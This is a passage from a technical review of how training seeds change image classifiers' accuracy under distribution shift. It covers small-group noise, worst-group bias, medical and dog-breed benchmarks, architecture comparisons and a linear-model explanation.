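The results for types II, III and V are consistent with noise, and type IV stands out only slightly. If no skin type had real extra variation, four independent tests would still produce at least one p-value of 0.03 or lower about 11% of the time. The type IV photographs may also be harder to classify, which would add noise that a shuffled group would not reproduce. D'Amour and colleagues call the p-values exploratory, which seems right. The p-values justify a larger test on type IV skin, but they don't show that the seed determines how well a model works for those patients.

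### Small groups and the worst group

The last column of the table shows how much group size alone can do. Suppose that every run has a true accuracy of 70% on every skin type. For the 109 type V photographs, the upper limit on noise is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 109) = 0.044

or 4.4 percentage points. For the whole test set it is 0.7 points. A researcher could see six times the spread on type V skin and conclude that the seed matters most for those patients, although the runs are identical in quality. The actual noise would probably be lower, and Jordan's formula could estimate it from the runs' results on single photographs.

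Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever group a model handles worst, can also mislead. It is the usual score on Waterbirds and on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. The lowest of several noisy scores tends to be low partly by chance, so worst-group accuracy is biased downward.

The same four skin types show the size of the bias. If all of them have a true accuracy of 70%, the noise is at its upper limit and errors in different groups are independent, the lowest of the four scores will average 67.4%. The model would appear to be 2.6 points worse on some group even though it is equally accurate on all four. The worst-group score would have a standard deviation of about 2.3 points across runs, more than three times the figure for the whole test set.

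Averaging each group's accuracy over ten runs before taking the minimum would reduce this bias to about 0.8 points. But if the seed really determines which group fares worst, averaging first hides the harm to patients, because a hospital will use one model, and that model's accuracy on its weakest group may be lower than any group's average. Averaging also can't correct for an unrepresentative set of 109 photographs, since every run is tested on the same ones.

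The bias nearly disappears when one group is much harder than the rest, because that group then almost always has the lowest score. That score is still noisy because the group is small.

### Portraits and census records

Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Randomness in Neural Network Training*, trained ResNet-18 ten times to detect one attribute, almost certainly blond hair, in CelebA portraits. They measured how much accuracy, false positive rate and false negative rate varied across runs for men, women, young people and old people, and divided each group's spread by the spread for all portraits together. The results varied most for men and for old people. They attribute this to the small number of positive examples in those groups. Of 162,770 portraits, only 1,387 show men with the attribute, compared with 22,880 that show women with it.

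Scarce examples could have this effect in two ways. If the training set contains few blond men, the network may learn a different rule in each run, which would be a real difference. Scores for blond men will also be noisy if the test set contains few of them, even if the network is stable across runs.

Differences in group size alone could produce the pattern that Zhuang and colleagues found. The false negative rate is the share of positive examples that a model misses, and only about one in 17 positive examples is a man. If the test set has the same proportions and the groups are equally difficult, noise would make the men's false negative rate vary 4.2 times as much as the overall rate. The factor would be 2.5 for old people and close to 1 for women and young people. The spread in accuracy would also be largest for old people and men, though by smaller factors. So the CelebA comparison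 is compatible with real instability but doesn't demonstrate it.

The same problem affects their results for single classes. Accuracy on one class varied up to 4 times as much as overall accuracy on CIFAR-10, and up to 23 times as much on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Each class contains a tenth of the test images in CIFAR-10 and a hundredth in CIFAR-100, so the smaller sample alone would make accuracy vary 3.2 and 10 times as much. The published figures are also for the most variable class, and accuracy is noisier on harder classes. With only ten runs per estimate, these two effects could plausibly explain the rest.

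Zhuang and colleagues conclude that randomness in training can make performance on parts of the population unacceptably variable. That may be true for an individual user whatever the cause of the variation, since a different seed can change the prediction for a particular portrait. But their comparison is not enough to show that some runs are fairer than others. They also report the spread for each group separately, which is not the same as the spread in worst-group accuracy.

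*On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (Ganesh, Chang and colleagues, 2023) gives better evidence of real differences between groups, though its main experiments use census records instead of images. The researchers trained a small network 50 times to predict income and compared its errors for men and women. Their measure, average odds, is the gap between the rates at which the model predicts "high income" for men and women with the same true label, averaged over the two labels. It varied widely across runs, while the overall score varied much less.

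Ganesh and colleagues then tested two effects of the seed separately. The spread in average odds shrank sharply when they fixed the order of the data and changed only the initial weights, but stayed as large as before when they fixed the initial weights and changed the order. Average odds also swung from one epoch to the next within a single run, and rose and fell together in runs that shared a data order, with an average correlation of about 0.94.

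Researchers could raise or lower a group's accuracy within one epoch by choosing the order of the training examples, with little effect on overall performance. This is hard to explain as test-set noise, because someone who controls only the order of the training data can't choose which test examples the model gets right by luck. The order must therefore change how the model treats the group.

It is unclear how far this carries over to image classifiers. The network had a single hidden layer of 64 units, and in the CelebA version of the experiment it received features from a fixed, pretrained ResNet-50, so most of the image processing was the same in every run. Ganesh and colleagues also report using one learning rate for all 300 epochs, whereas Jordan lowered his to zero by the end of training, which should weaken the influence of the last batches.

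### Tissue slides from a new hospital

On Camelyon17, the collection of lymph-node slides, runs differ too much for group size to be the main worry. In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) trained DenseNet-121 from scratch with ten seeds on 302,436 patches from three hospitals. They used a fourth hospital for validation and a fifth, whose slides looked least like the others, for the final test.

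| Source of the patches | Patches | Slides | Average accuracy (%) | Seed spread (points) | Largest noise if patches are independent (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three training hospitals | 33,560 | 30 | 93.2 | 5.2 | 0.14 |
| Fourth hospital | 34,904 | 10 | 84.9 | 3.1 | 0.19 |
| Fifth hospital | 85,054 | 10 | 70.3 | 6.4 | 0.16 |

The spread at the fifth hospital is about 25 times the true spread that Jordan estimated for ImageNet-Sketch. Because the spread is so large, Koh and colleagues ask researchers who submit results on Camelyon17 to train with ten seeds, instead of the three they require for other datasets. With a spread of 6.4 points, the standard error of the average is 3.7 points for three runs and 2.0 points for ten.

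But the spread at the familiar hospitals is also large, about 50 times the 0.10 points that Picard measured for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Ten runs can't reliably distinguish a spread of 5.2 from one of 6.4. These results therefore don't fit the usual description of underspecification, because the runs varied widely even on familiar data.

Part of the reason may be how Koh and colleagues ended training. They trained each model for at most five epochs and kept the version with the highest accuracy at the fourth hospital. This evens out the scores at that hospital but not at the others, and they mention it as one reason why scores vary more at the fifth hospital than at the fourth. The stopping point may matter a good deal, since Teney and colleagues found that accuracy at a new hospital can fall while held-out accuracy rises. But it can't fully explain Camelyon17's erratic results, because Miller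 and colleagues also saw wide variation at the new hospital among many other networks.

The noise limits in the table assume that the patches are independent, but all 85,054 test patches come from only ten slides, and patches from the same slide share its staining and its patient's tissue. If a model tended to succeed or fail on whole slides, the sample would behave more like ten images than 85,054, and noise could reach 14 points. The runs certainly differ on these ten slides, but it is uncertain whether they would differ as much across all the hospital's slides.

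Another result suggests that unfamiliarity isn't the only cause of the instability. Koh and colleagues moved one of the fifth hospital's ten slides into the training data and tested on the other nine. Average accuracy rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, while the spread across seeds went from 6.3 to 9.8 points. Ten runs are too few to establish that the spread grew, but training on a slide with the new hospital's staining did not visibly make the runs more alike.

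Accuracy doesn't always vary widely across seeds when laboratory conditions change. The same benchmark includes RxRx1, a set of microscope images of human cells that the classifier must sort by which of 1,139 genetic treatments the cells received. The test images come from experimental batches that were not in the training data. Accuracy fell from 35.9% to 29.9% under this shift, but the standard deviation across three seeds was 0.4 points in both cases, and noise could account for up to about 0.25 of that. These models started from ImageNet weights and trained for 90 epochs, while the Camelyon17 models started from random weights and trained for five. Either difference, or the data themselves, could explain why accuracy varied so much less across seeds on RxRx1.

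### Capsule endoscopy in 2026

A medical result from July 2026 also shows a modest spread. In capsule endoscopy, a patient swallows a pill-sized camera, and a classifier sorts the frames into categories such as ulcer, bleeding or normal tissue. Hanson and Jha (2026), in *Benchmarking the Domain Gap*, fine-tuned pretrained networks on frames from a Norwegian hospital, then tested the networks on other Norwegian frames and on frames from a hospital in Delhi and two German sites.

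Two networks, Swin-B and CAFormer-S18, were each trained with three seeds. The score, macro-F1, combines the share of true cases found with the share of detections that are correct, and gives every class equal weight. Across the six combinations of network and test set, the standard deviation between seeds ranged from 0.60 to 1.21 points on a 100-point scale. Swin-B's average score was 12.2 points lower on the Delhi frames than on the Norwegian frames, so nearly all of the drop was common to its three runs.

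A standard deviation from three runs is typically off by about half. The largest of six such estimates would usually be more than twice the smallest even if the true spreads were identical, so the range isn't evidence that an unfamiliar hospital made the runs diverge. It doesn't rule out a moderate increase either. Hanson and Jha treat the seed results as indicative only.

Small groups complicate this result too. The German test set has 3,560 frames, but only 60 show a foreign body, and that class counts for an eighth of the score. Noise in a run's accuracy on those 60 frames could reach 6.5 points, which would shift the overall score by 0.8 points. That is close to the average spread that Hanson and Jha report, so some of their spread on the German frames may come from this one class.

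### Dogs on unfamiliar backgrounds

Spawrious, a dataset of pictures of four dog breeds, tests whether a classifier has learned to recognize the breed or the background. In the training pictures, each breed tends to appear against particular backgrounds, such as desert or snow, and the test pictures change these pairings. In the "one-to-one" versions, each breed goes with one background, and in the harder "many-to-many" versions, groups of breeds go with groups of backgrounds.

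Napoli and White (2026), in *Order Matters*, fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-18 on all six versions and repeated every experiment five times. Their error bars are standard errors, which describe the uncertainty of the average over the five repeats, so the table multiplies them by √5 (about 2.24) to give the standard deviation between repeats. It shows results for ordinary training and for their own method, which also uses unlabelled pictures with the test backgrounds. This method trains the network to process the unlabelled and training pictures alike, and orders the training data to make the comparison between them less noisy.

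| Version of Spawrious | Ordinary training: accuracy ± standard error (%) | Standard deviation (points) | New method: accuracy ± standard error (%) | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one, easy | 68.6 ± 1.7 | 3.8 | 93.5 ± 1.3 | 2.9 |
| One-to-one, medium | 62.6 ± 0.8 | 1.8 | 56.4 ± 2.4 | 5.4 |
| One-to-one, hard | 62.1 ± 0.7 | 1.6 | 85.1 ± 1.9 | 4.2 |
| Many-to-many, easy | 70.2 ± 1.8 | 4.0 | 88.6 ± 0.8 | 1.8 |
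| Many-to-many, medium | 45.0 ± 1.3 | 2.9 | 70.5 ± 7.8 | 17.4 |
| Many-to-many, hard | 43.0 ± 1.2 | 2.7 | 62.1 ± 10.9 | 24.4 |

The new method raises average accuracy on the hardest version by 19 points, but with a standard deviation of 24.4, at least one of the five repeats must have landed more than 20 points from that average. Mistaking the 10.9 for a standard deviation would understate the variation by more than half. Ordinary training varied much less between repeats but was also much less accurate.

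These figures reflect more than the seed, because Napoli and White also drew new training settings, such as the learning rate, and split the data afresh in each repeat. Both changes probably add to the variation, so the spread from the seed alone is likely to be smaller, though by an unknown amount. With only five repeats, each standard deviation is also uncertain by about a third. Repeating the hardest version with the settings and data split fixed would show whether the seed alone can determine if the method works.

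## How the seed spread compares with differences between architectures

An architecture specifies how many layers a network has, how wide they are and how they connect. An engineer choosing between two architectures often has only one published score for each, and either score could have been different with another seed. This matters less when the architectures' scores are far apart. Under distribution shift, weak and strong ImageNet networks differ much more in score than runs that differ only in seed. Networks with about the same held-out accuracy differ less, so the seed accounts for more of the difference between them. It accounts for even more when comparing answers to individual images instead of total scores.

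### Weak and strong networks together

D'Amour and colleagues ran the same tests on ResNet-50 and BiT. On average, BiT scored 26 points higher on ObjectNet, where the seed spreads were 0.2 points for ResNet-50 and 0.5 for BiT. On heavily pixelated photographs, it scored 36 points higher, with seed spreads of 2.4 and 0.8. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of the 50 ResNet-50 runs would still trail the average BiT run by about 30 points on the pixelated photographs.

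Architecture is only one reason for these gaps. The BiT network has 101 layers, each three times the usual width, and was trained on far more data than ResNet-50. It also scores 10 points higher on clean images, and networks that are more accurate on clean images are usually more accurate on damaged ones.

A common way to summarise such a comparison is the share of variance due to the seed. Let *s* be the seed spread and *a* the standard deviation of the architectures' average accuracies. The share is then

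*s*² / (*s*² + *a*²)

For ResNet-50 and BiT, the seed's share of the variance is about 0.04% on ObjectNet and 0.5% under pixelation. The share is calculated from the squares of the two spreads, so a seed spread one third as large as the spread between architectures gives a share of 10%.

Two networks are a very small sample, and these two are unusually far apart. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. They call 78 of the models standard, meaning those models were trained only on the usual ImageNet photographs, without any technique aimed at robustness. For each model, they list the held-out accuracy and the average accuracy over 38 corruption tests, each at five levels of severity.

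Usable scores exist for 56 standard models, counting each architecture once and leaving out modified versions. Their accuracies on corrupted images range from 20% to 62%, with a standard deviation of 10.7 points. Even a seed spread of 1 point, as in *Suppress and Diversify*, would account for less than 1% of that variance. Someone checking whether a large modern network is more accurate on corrupted images than AlexNet, from 2012, can safely ignore the seed.

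### Networks with nearly equal held-out accuracy

Engineers usually compare the robustness of networks that do about equally well on familiar images, and seldom choose between AlexNet and a modern network. Taori and colleagues argue that robustness measurements should always take held-out accuracy into account. In their example, one model falls from 80% to 75% under shift and another falls from 90% to 76%. The second is more accurate on the shifted images, but it lost 14 points while the first lost 5.

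Their measure, effective robustness, is a model's accuracy under shift minus the accuracy predicted from its held-out score. The prediction comes from a line fitted to the standard models, on a scale much like the probit scale Miller and colleagues used. A standard model should have an effective robustness near zero.

A simpler way to hold accuracy constant is to pick out standard models within one percentage point of each other on the ImageNet validation set. The scores that Taori and colleagues published contain several such groups. The middle one includes ResNet-50, for which they list four plain, separately trained copies. These scored between 41.6% and 42.1% on the corruption tests. The other networks in that group did better:

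- EfficientNet-B0 scored 43.8%;
- a version of ResNet-101 scored 44.8%;
- DPN-68 scored 45.5%;
- DenseNet-169 scored 46.7%, although it had the lowest held-out accuracy of the group.

The standard deviation is 0.25 points across the four copies of ResNet-50 and 1.8 points across the five architectures. The table shows the formula's results for these five architectures and two other groups, first with a seed spread of 0.25 points and then with the 1 point from *Suppress and Diversify*. Each architecture has one run, except ResNet-50, whose entry is the average of the four copies.

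| Held-out accuracy (%) | Architectures | Accuracy on corruptions (%) | Standard deviation (points) | Seed share if the seed spread is 0.25 | Seed share if the seed spread is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56.5–83.1 | 56 | 20.2–61.8 | 10.7 | 0.05% | 1% |
| 73.5–74.4 | 5 | 36.4–44.8 | 3.6 | 0.5% | 8% |
| 75.6–76.5 | 5 | 41.8–46.7 | 1.8 | 2% | 29% |
| 77.1–77.9 | 7 | 45.6–50.0 | 1.8 | 2% | 30% |

Holding accuracy constant reduces the spread between architectures from nearly 11 points to between 2 and 4. This makes the seed spread larger by comparison, but how much larger depends heavily on which estimate of the seed spread is right.

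Neither figure properly measures the seed spread for these networks. The four copies of ResNet-50 came from different teams whose recipes differed as well as their seeds, which would tend to make 0.25 too high, but a standard deviation from four copies is typically off by about 40%. Test-set noise alone could reach 0.22 points, so the true spread might be close to zero. The 1-point figure comes from a smaller network and an unusual training method, and it falls to 0.5 without the best run. At 0.5 points, the share in the middle group would be 7%. A share of a few percent seems most likely for ordinary training, but the evidence is limited.

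Averaging over 38 tests also hides much of the seed's effect. Only two of the 38 tests involve pixelation. Even if the 2.4-point spread that D'Amour and colleagues found at the highest severity applied at all five levels, it would add only 0.13 points to the spread of the average, provided accuracy on the other corruptions did not vary with accuracy on pixelation. The seed could matter much more on heavy pixelation alone. If architectures of equal held-out accuracy had a standard deviation of 5 points there, which is a guess, the seed would contribute nearly a fifth of the total variance. An engineer who cares about one kind of damage therefore has more reason to worry about the seed than one who cares about the average.

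### Other test sets, and the part played by the recipe

On ImageNet-V2, by contrast, architectures hardly differ once held-out accuracy is taken into account. The standard deviation of effective robustness was 0.57, 0.42 and 0.16 points in the table's three groups, from least to most accurate, and 0.47 points for the four copies of ResNet-50. Test-set noise could reach 0.48 points on 10,000 images, so these figures are no evidence that changing the architecture has more effect than retraining the same one. Most of the variance may be noise, so it makes little sense to ask what share is due to the seed.

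This fits the view of Taori and colleagues that a different architecture brings little robustness beyond what its higher accuracy predicts. Their data support the claim well for V2, but it is only roughly true for corruptions, where there is a 5-point gap between ResNet-50 and DenseNet-169.

ObjectNet probably lies between the two. Taori and colleagues plot its scores instead of listing them, but they report that held-out accuracy accounts for 95% of the variance among standard models on their transformed scale. If those models' ObjectNet accuracies have a standard deviation of 8 points, the remaining 5% of the variance corresponds to a scatter of about 1.8 points around the line. Jordan estimated a true seed spread of 0.18 points for ResNet-18 on ObjectNet, which would account for about 1% of that remaining variance. If the standard deviation were 4 points, the share would be 4%. Jordan's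 spread on ImageNet-Sketch was larger, at 0.26 points, but the seed would account for at least a tenth of the variance there only if architectures of equal accuracy differed by less than about 0.8 points.

All these calculations combine networks and training recipes from different sources, and Taori and colleagues mostly collected models that others had trained, so the shares are accurate to within an order of magnitude at best.

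The larger figure is also hard to attribute to architecture because each network had its own training recipe, and the recipe can matter more than the design. Taori and colleagues include a ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix, two techniques that distort the training images in unusual ways. Its held-out accuracy is 75.8%, in line with the plain copies, but it scores 58.3% on the corruption tests, more than 16 points above them. That difference is over three times the gap between the best and worst architectures in the middle group. On V2 the same network is slightly below the trend, so its advantage doesn't extend to new photographs of the familiar kind.

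Smaller differences in recipe may also have an effect. The testbed contains two versions of ResNet-152 from different sources. One scores 78.3% on ordinary photographs and 47.8% on corrupted ones, while the other scores 77.4% and 50.0%. The two may differ in minor details of design, but the 2.2-point gap on corrupted photographs is larger than the standard deviation between architectures in two of the three groups, even though the networks are nearly identical. Training therefore probably causes part of the apparent effect of architecture. If so, when researchers compare architectures under one common recipe, the seed accounts for a larger share of the variation than the table suggests.

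Separating these influences would require training several architectures with the same recipe and many seeds per architecture. The 2026 capsule endoscopy study by Hanson and Jha comes close to this design, but its two architectures and three seeds are too few to estimate each influence's share of the variation. The networks in the 2020 testbed are also old, so its figures may not apply to the leading classifiers of 2026.

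### Which images two networks get right

Two networks can have the same accuracy and still classify different images correctly. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, 2021) measures this with "error inconsistency", the share of images that exactly one of two models classifies correctly. This is stricter than the disagreement rate of D'Amour and colleagues, which also counts images that two models get wrong in different ways.

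One study compared a ResNet-50 with other networks on the ImageNet validation images, using only models with 74% to 78% accuracy so that all were about equally good. It also combined the outputs of each pair into a single prediction, which usually matches that of the more confident model, and measured the accuracy of the result.

| Main difference from the first ResNet-50 | Models compared | Images only one gets right (%) | Accuracy of the combined pair (%) |
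|---|---|---|---|
| New random start only | 1 | 8.5 | 77.3 |
| Training settings | 26 | 8.5–11.3 | 76.7–77.5 |
| Architecture | 17 | 10.3–14.7 | 77.5–79.7 |
| Training method | 2 | 12.5–12.8 | 77.9–78.4 |
| Training data | 4 | 12.5–23.0 | 79.7–83.4 |

The categories are partly cumulative, because a model with a different architecture usually has different settings too, and models with different training data often differ in everything else. The most different of these, ALIGN, learned from captioned web images and was not trained on ImageNet's labels.

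Changing only the seed produces most of the effect of changing the architecture. A retrained ResNet-50 differs from the original on 8.5% of images, about three quarters of the 11.4% median for the 17 other architectures. A ResNet-50 with a little dropout (a technique that switches off random parts of the network during training) also differs on 8.5%, so a slight change in the settings adds almost nothing.

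All of these figures are low compared with the error inconsistency of about 36% expected from two networks with 76% accuracy that err independently. Networks of every design therefore share most of their mistakes, presumably because some images are hard or wrongly labelled.

The seed row comes from one pair of models, which matters less than it might seem. The figure is a share of 50,000 images, so noise from the test set is only about 0.1 percentage points. D'Amour and colleagues also found that disagreement hardly varies between pairs of seeds. It averaged 16% among their ResNet-50 runs, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 percentage points. If the two experiments are comparable, one run is right in about half of all disagreements between seeds, and both are wrong in the rest.

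The seed accounts for three quarters here, but only a few percent of the variance in corruption scores. The two figures measure different quantities on different images. Two ResNet-50 runs each correctly classify about 2,100 images that the other gets wrong, and these differences cancel out in the total scores.

Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues also found that changing the architecture affects a pair of models differently from changing the seed. They compared how confident each model was about the images that only one of them got right. When the models differed only in seed, neither was noticeably more confident on the images that it alone got right. When ResNet-50 was paired with another architecture, EfficientNet-B3, each model tended to be more confident where it alone was correct, though not in any particular group of classes. When ResNet-50 was paired with CLIP, which also learned from captioned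 images, the models specialised by subject, with CLIP better at man-made objects and ResNet-50 better at animals and other natural things.

The accuracy of the combined pairs supports this. Combining two seeds raised accuracy by about 1 point over the average of the two. Combining ResNet-50 with EfficientNet-B0 raised it by about 2 points, and combining it with ALIGN raised it by more than 7. On familiar photographs, networks that differ only in seed thus seem to learn similar things and disagree mainly on hard images, while a network trained on other data seems to learn different things.

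These measurements cover only held-out images. On ObjectNet, D'Amour and colleagues measured disagreement between seeds but not between architectures. ResNet-50 runs disagreed on 51% of ObjectNet images, compared with 24.5% of ordinary photographs from the same classes. The 26-point accuracy gap between ResNet-50 and BiT means that they disagree on at least 26% of images, and the actual rate must be higher. Comparing their stored predictions image by image would show whether the seed still accounts for a large share of the differences under shift.

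### A test set built from one network's failures

ImageNet-A, which covers 200 ImageNet classes, shows how a test set can depend on a single training run. According to Taori and colleagues, its makers collected labelled images from Flickr, iNaturalist and other websites and kept the ones that a trained ResNet-50 misclassified. That network scores zero by construction, so its score doesn't measure its robustness.

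A ResNet-50 trained with another seed is not guaranteed to fail in this way. The error inconsistency figures from Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues suggest how large the difference could be. Their first ResNet-50 misclassified about 23.5% of the validation images. The retrained copy got some of these right, amounting to roughly 4% of all validation images. On a test set built from the first network's mistakes on ordinary photographs, the copy would therefore score about 18%, the 17 other architectures roughly 20% to 30%, and ALIGN nearly 50%. The two ResNet-50 runs would differ by 18 points despite being equally good. The other architectures would also look more robust than the retrained ResNet-50, partly because they share fewer of the first network's mistakes.

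The actual scores on ImageNet-A are lower than this estimate. Taori and colleagues found that networks with lower held-out accuracy than ResNet-50 did little better than chance, which is 0.5%. Above ResNet-50's accuracy, each additional point of held-out accuracy came with at least 8 more points on ImageNet-A. If the images were mainly one run's accidental mistakes, weaker networks of other designs should have recognised a fair number of them. Their failure suggests that most of the images were hard for every network of that generation.

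A retrained ResNet-50 would then also score low, though probably not exactly zero. Taori and colleagues report that, across many separately trained versions of ResNet-50, alterations to the network had little effect on ImageNet-A accuracy. This support is indirect, because those networks differ in more than the seed. Their paper plots the ImageNet-A results without listing the scores, so it gives no exact figure for a plain retrained copy.

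They think the filtering largely causes the sharp bend at ResNet-50's accuracy. The bend makes ImageNet-A a poor dataset for comparing the seed spread with the spread between architectures. Below it, nearly all networks score close to zero, so they can't differ much. Above it, small differences in ImageNet accuracy become large differences on ImageNet-A. A fairer test would filter the images with several runs of several architectures and exclude all of those networks from the comparison.

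## Why runs diverge under shift and what narrows the gap

The random seed determines the initial weights, the order of the data and the random image augmentations. On images from the training distribution, varying any one of these alone produces nearly as much variation between runs as varying all three. So does an otherwise negligible change to a single weight.

### A tiny change is enough

In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) trained a 14-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 500 epochs. They varied one source of randomness at a time, with 100 runs for each, and used slower, deterministic software to keep hardware rounding fixed when they weren't testing it. In the last set of runs, they fixed every source of randomness and changed only one randomly chosen weight, by the smallest amount the computer can represent.

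| What varied between runs | Standard deviation of accuracy (points) | Images on which two runs disagree (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | 0.23 | 10.7 |
| Data order | 0.25 | 10.6 |
| Image alterations | 0.23 | 10.7 |
| Hardware rounding | 0.22 | 10.5 |
| All of these | 0.26 | 10.7 |
| One weight, by the smallest possible amount | 0.21 | 10.6 |

Such a change could turn a weight of −0.0066514308 into −0.0066514313. In one comparison, the altered and unaltered networks differed in accuracy by 0.18 percentage points after one epoch, 2.33 after two and 10.42 after three. By the end of training both scored about 90%, but their weights were very different.

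The start of training is not especially sensitive to randomness. When Summers and Dinneen kept all runs identical for the first 50 epochs, the final accuracies varied almost as much as when the runs differed from the start. The variation shrank only gradually as they delayed the randomness further.

Jordan repeated the experiment with one initial weight multiplied by 1.001. After 128 epochs, the altered and unaltered networks disagreed on 5.14% of CIFAR-10 test images on average, compared with 5.19% for two runs with entirely different seeds. Changing only the first batch of images had a similar effect.

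Varying one source of randomness changes the results about as much as varying all of them only when training is long. In short runs, changing one weight made networks disagree on 7.0% to 7.5% of images, compared with about 8.5% for new seeds. After a single epoch, varying one of the three sources gave 25% to 40% less variance in accuracy than varying all three. After 64 epochs, varying only the initial weights gave a standard deviation of 0.158 points, and varying everything gave 0.160. Jordan cites some earlier studies that found the initial weights more important than the data order, and one that found the opposite. Differences in training length or learning rate may explain the disagreement.

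All these measurements use held-out images, where most of the seed spread is test-set noise. As with BiT on ObjectNet, the disagreement rate sets a limit on that noise. If two runs disagree on a share *d* of *n* images, its standard deviation is at most

√(*d*/2*n*)

For 10.7% disagreement on 10,000 images, the limit is 0.23 points, so noise could account for nearly all the variation in the table. A tiny change to one weight therefore produces a network that makes different mistakes but isn't necessarily better or worse.

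### Image generators behave differently

In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) repeatedly trained an image-generating network on ImageNet and found a clear difference between sources of randomness. They scored it with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of 50,000 generated images with those of real ones, and lower scores are better. These networks have an additional source of randomness because training adds fresh random noise to the images at every update.

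| What varied between runs | Standard deviation of FID | Share of the full spread (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.438 | 100 |
| Noise added during training | 0.336 | 77 |
| Initial weights | 0.294 | 67 |
| Data order | 0.221 | 51 |
| Hardware rounding only | 0.047 | 11 |

Because of the hardware, runs with identical seeds typically ended with weights that differed by 5% to 6% of their overall size, but the runs' FID scores were almost equal.

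The contrast with classifiers may come from what the two studies measured. In their main experiment, Dufour and colleagues scored each network on ten separate sets of generated pictures and compared the averages. Averaging removes most of the sampling noise, so the remaining spread mainly reflects real differences in quality. Summers and Dinneen measured accuracy on one fixed test set, where even a small change produces the full amount of noise if it reshuffles a network's mistakes.

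The source of randomness could matter for classifiers under shift, where the differences between runs are real. Nobody appears to have tested this. Researchers could train copies of ResNet-50 that differ only by a slight change to one weight, then score them on heavily pixelated photographs, where the seed spread is 2.4 points. If the copies varied much less than that, fixing the initial weights or the data order might make results under shift more repeatable, but if they varied just as much, fixing only part of the seed would not help.

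### A weight that training never changes

A classifier with only two weights shows how runs can be identical on familiar images and still differ under shift. It has to tell birds from cars using two features of a picture:

- *x*₁ describes the object's shape and is +1 for a bird-like shape and −1 for a car-like one;
- *x*₂ measures how blocky the picture is, and is 0 for every training photograph.

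The classifier computes a score, *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, and labels the picture "bird" if the score is positive and "car" if it is negative. Suppose 88% of the pictures with a bird-like shape show birds, and 88% of those with a car-like shape show cars.

Each training update changes a weight by an amount proportional to the value of its feature. Training moves *w*₁ to about 2, the value that best fits the training labels, wherever it started. But *x*₂ is always 0, so *w*₂ keeps its random initial value.

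| Run | Initial *w*₁ | Initial *w*₂ | Final *w*₁ | Final *w*₂ | Score for a bird shape, ordinary photograph | Score for a bird shape, blocky picture (*x*₂ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 3 |
| B | −0.8 | −0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 0.1 | −1.5 | 2 | −1.5 | 2 | −1 |

All three runs are 88% accurate on ordinary photographs. On blocky pictures, run C gives negative scores to both bird shapes and car shapes, so it answers "car" every time. If half the pictures show cars, its accuracy falls to 50%, while runs A and B stay at 88%.

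If the initial *w*₂ comes from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, about 32% of runs fail this way. The seed spread is then zero on ordinary photographs and about 18 points on blocky pictures. With half the blockiness (*x*₂ = 1), fewer than 5% of runs fail.

In each run, the leftover weight pushes every blocky picture towards the same answer, so the run's mistakes on different pictures occur together. The spread between runs would therefore remain even on an unlimited test set, where independent errors would cancel out.

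The same thing happens when two features always change together. Suppose *x*₂ now describes the background, and every bird-like shape in the training set appears against a natural background and every car-like one against a street. Training then determines only the sum of the two weights, and their difference stays at its initial value. For a bird on a street, the score equals that difference, so the predicted class depends on the seed.

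D'Amour and colleagues found a similar effect in real genetic data. They built 1,000 linear models to predict eye pressure, each using a different selection from groups of genetic variants that nearly always occur together. The models did about equally well on British patients but varied far more on a "non-British" group, and the rank correlation between performance on the two groups was only 0.135. The differences came from the choice of variants, not from a training seed, but the cause is the same, because the British data was not enough to determine which of several related variants mattered.

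### The general result for linear classifiers

*Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* proves a general version of the blocky-picture example. It concerns logistic regression, the type of linear classifier used above. Suppose the training inputs vary only in some directions, and call the space of those directions *W*. If the training loss has a minimum and the step size is suitable, gradient descent ends at

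final weights = *w*\* + the part of the initial weights perpendicular to *W*

The first term, *w*\*, depends only on the training data, so every run learns the same one. The second term keeps its initial value throughout training. All runs therefore give the same answers if a shift only rearranges inputs within *W*, but their answers depend on the initial weights if it adds variation outside *W*.

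Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested whether pretraining helps vision transformers under four shifts, which they created by altering ImageNet. Two of the shifts added nothing new to the test images. In one, a colour tint was linked to the label during training but not in the test, and in the other, the class frequencies changed. The other two shifts added something unfamiliar, either random tints or upside-down pictures. After adjusting for held-out accuracy, pretrained networks were considerably more accurate on the unfamiliar images than networks trained from scratch, but had almost no advantage under the first two shifts.

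The pattern fits the theory because pretraining changes the initial weights, which should matter only for unfamiliar variation. But the experiment compared average accuracy, not the variation between seeds. Jordan comes closer to testing this, since he found a larger spread on ImageNet-Sketch than on ImageNet-V2, although the sketches are also harder. He writes that this result shows the theory is "directly true for neural networks", but elsewhere in the paper he says the reason for the extra variance is unknown.

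Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to tell ImageNet photographs from the pictures in other test sets, and used it to separate the ImageNet-Sketch pictures that could pass for ImageNet images from the rest. Scoring Jordan's 1,000 networks on each group separately would be a sharper test. If the theory is right, the networks should vary much less on the ImageNet-like group, even when the pictures compared are equally difficult.

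One recent observation fits the theory less well. *GRAIN* (2026) proposes a training method to reduce variation between runs. Its image experiments began with three convolutional networks (an older design that includes ResNets) and a vision transformer. All four varied negligibly when trained on balanced data. When some classes were rare in the training data, the convolutional networks varied modestly and the transformer varied more. The test images were ordinary and evenly balanced, so they contained nothing new, and by the linear theory the initial weights should not have mattered. The most likely explanation is that a large network can't learn what a rare class looks like from a handful of images. If so, the boundary between familiar and new images is much less clear than in the theory.

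### Equal error, different weaknesses

D'Amour and colleagues analysed a model closer to a real network. It has one hidden layer, and predicts a number from an input *x*:

*f*(*x*) = *θ* · *σ*(*Wx*)

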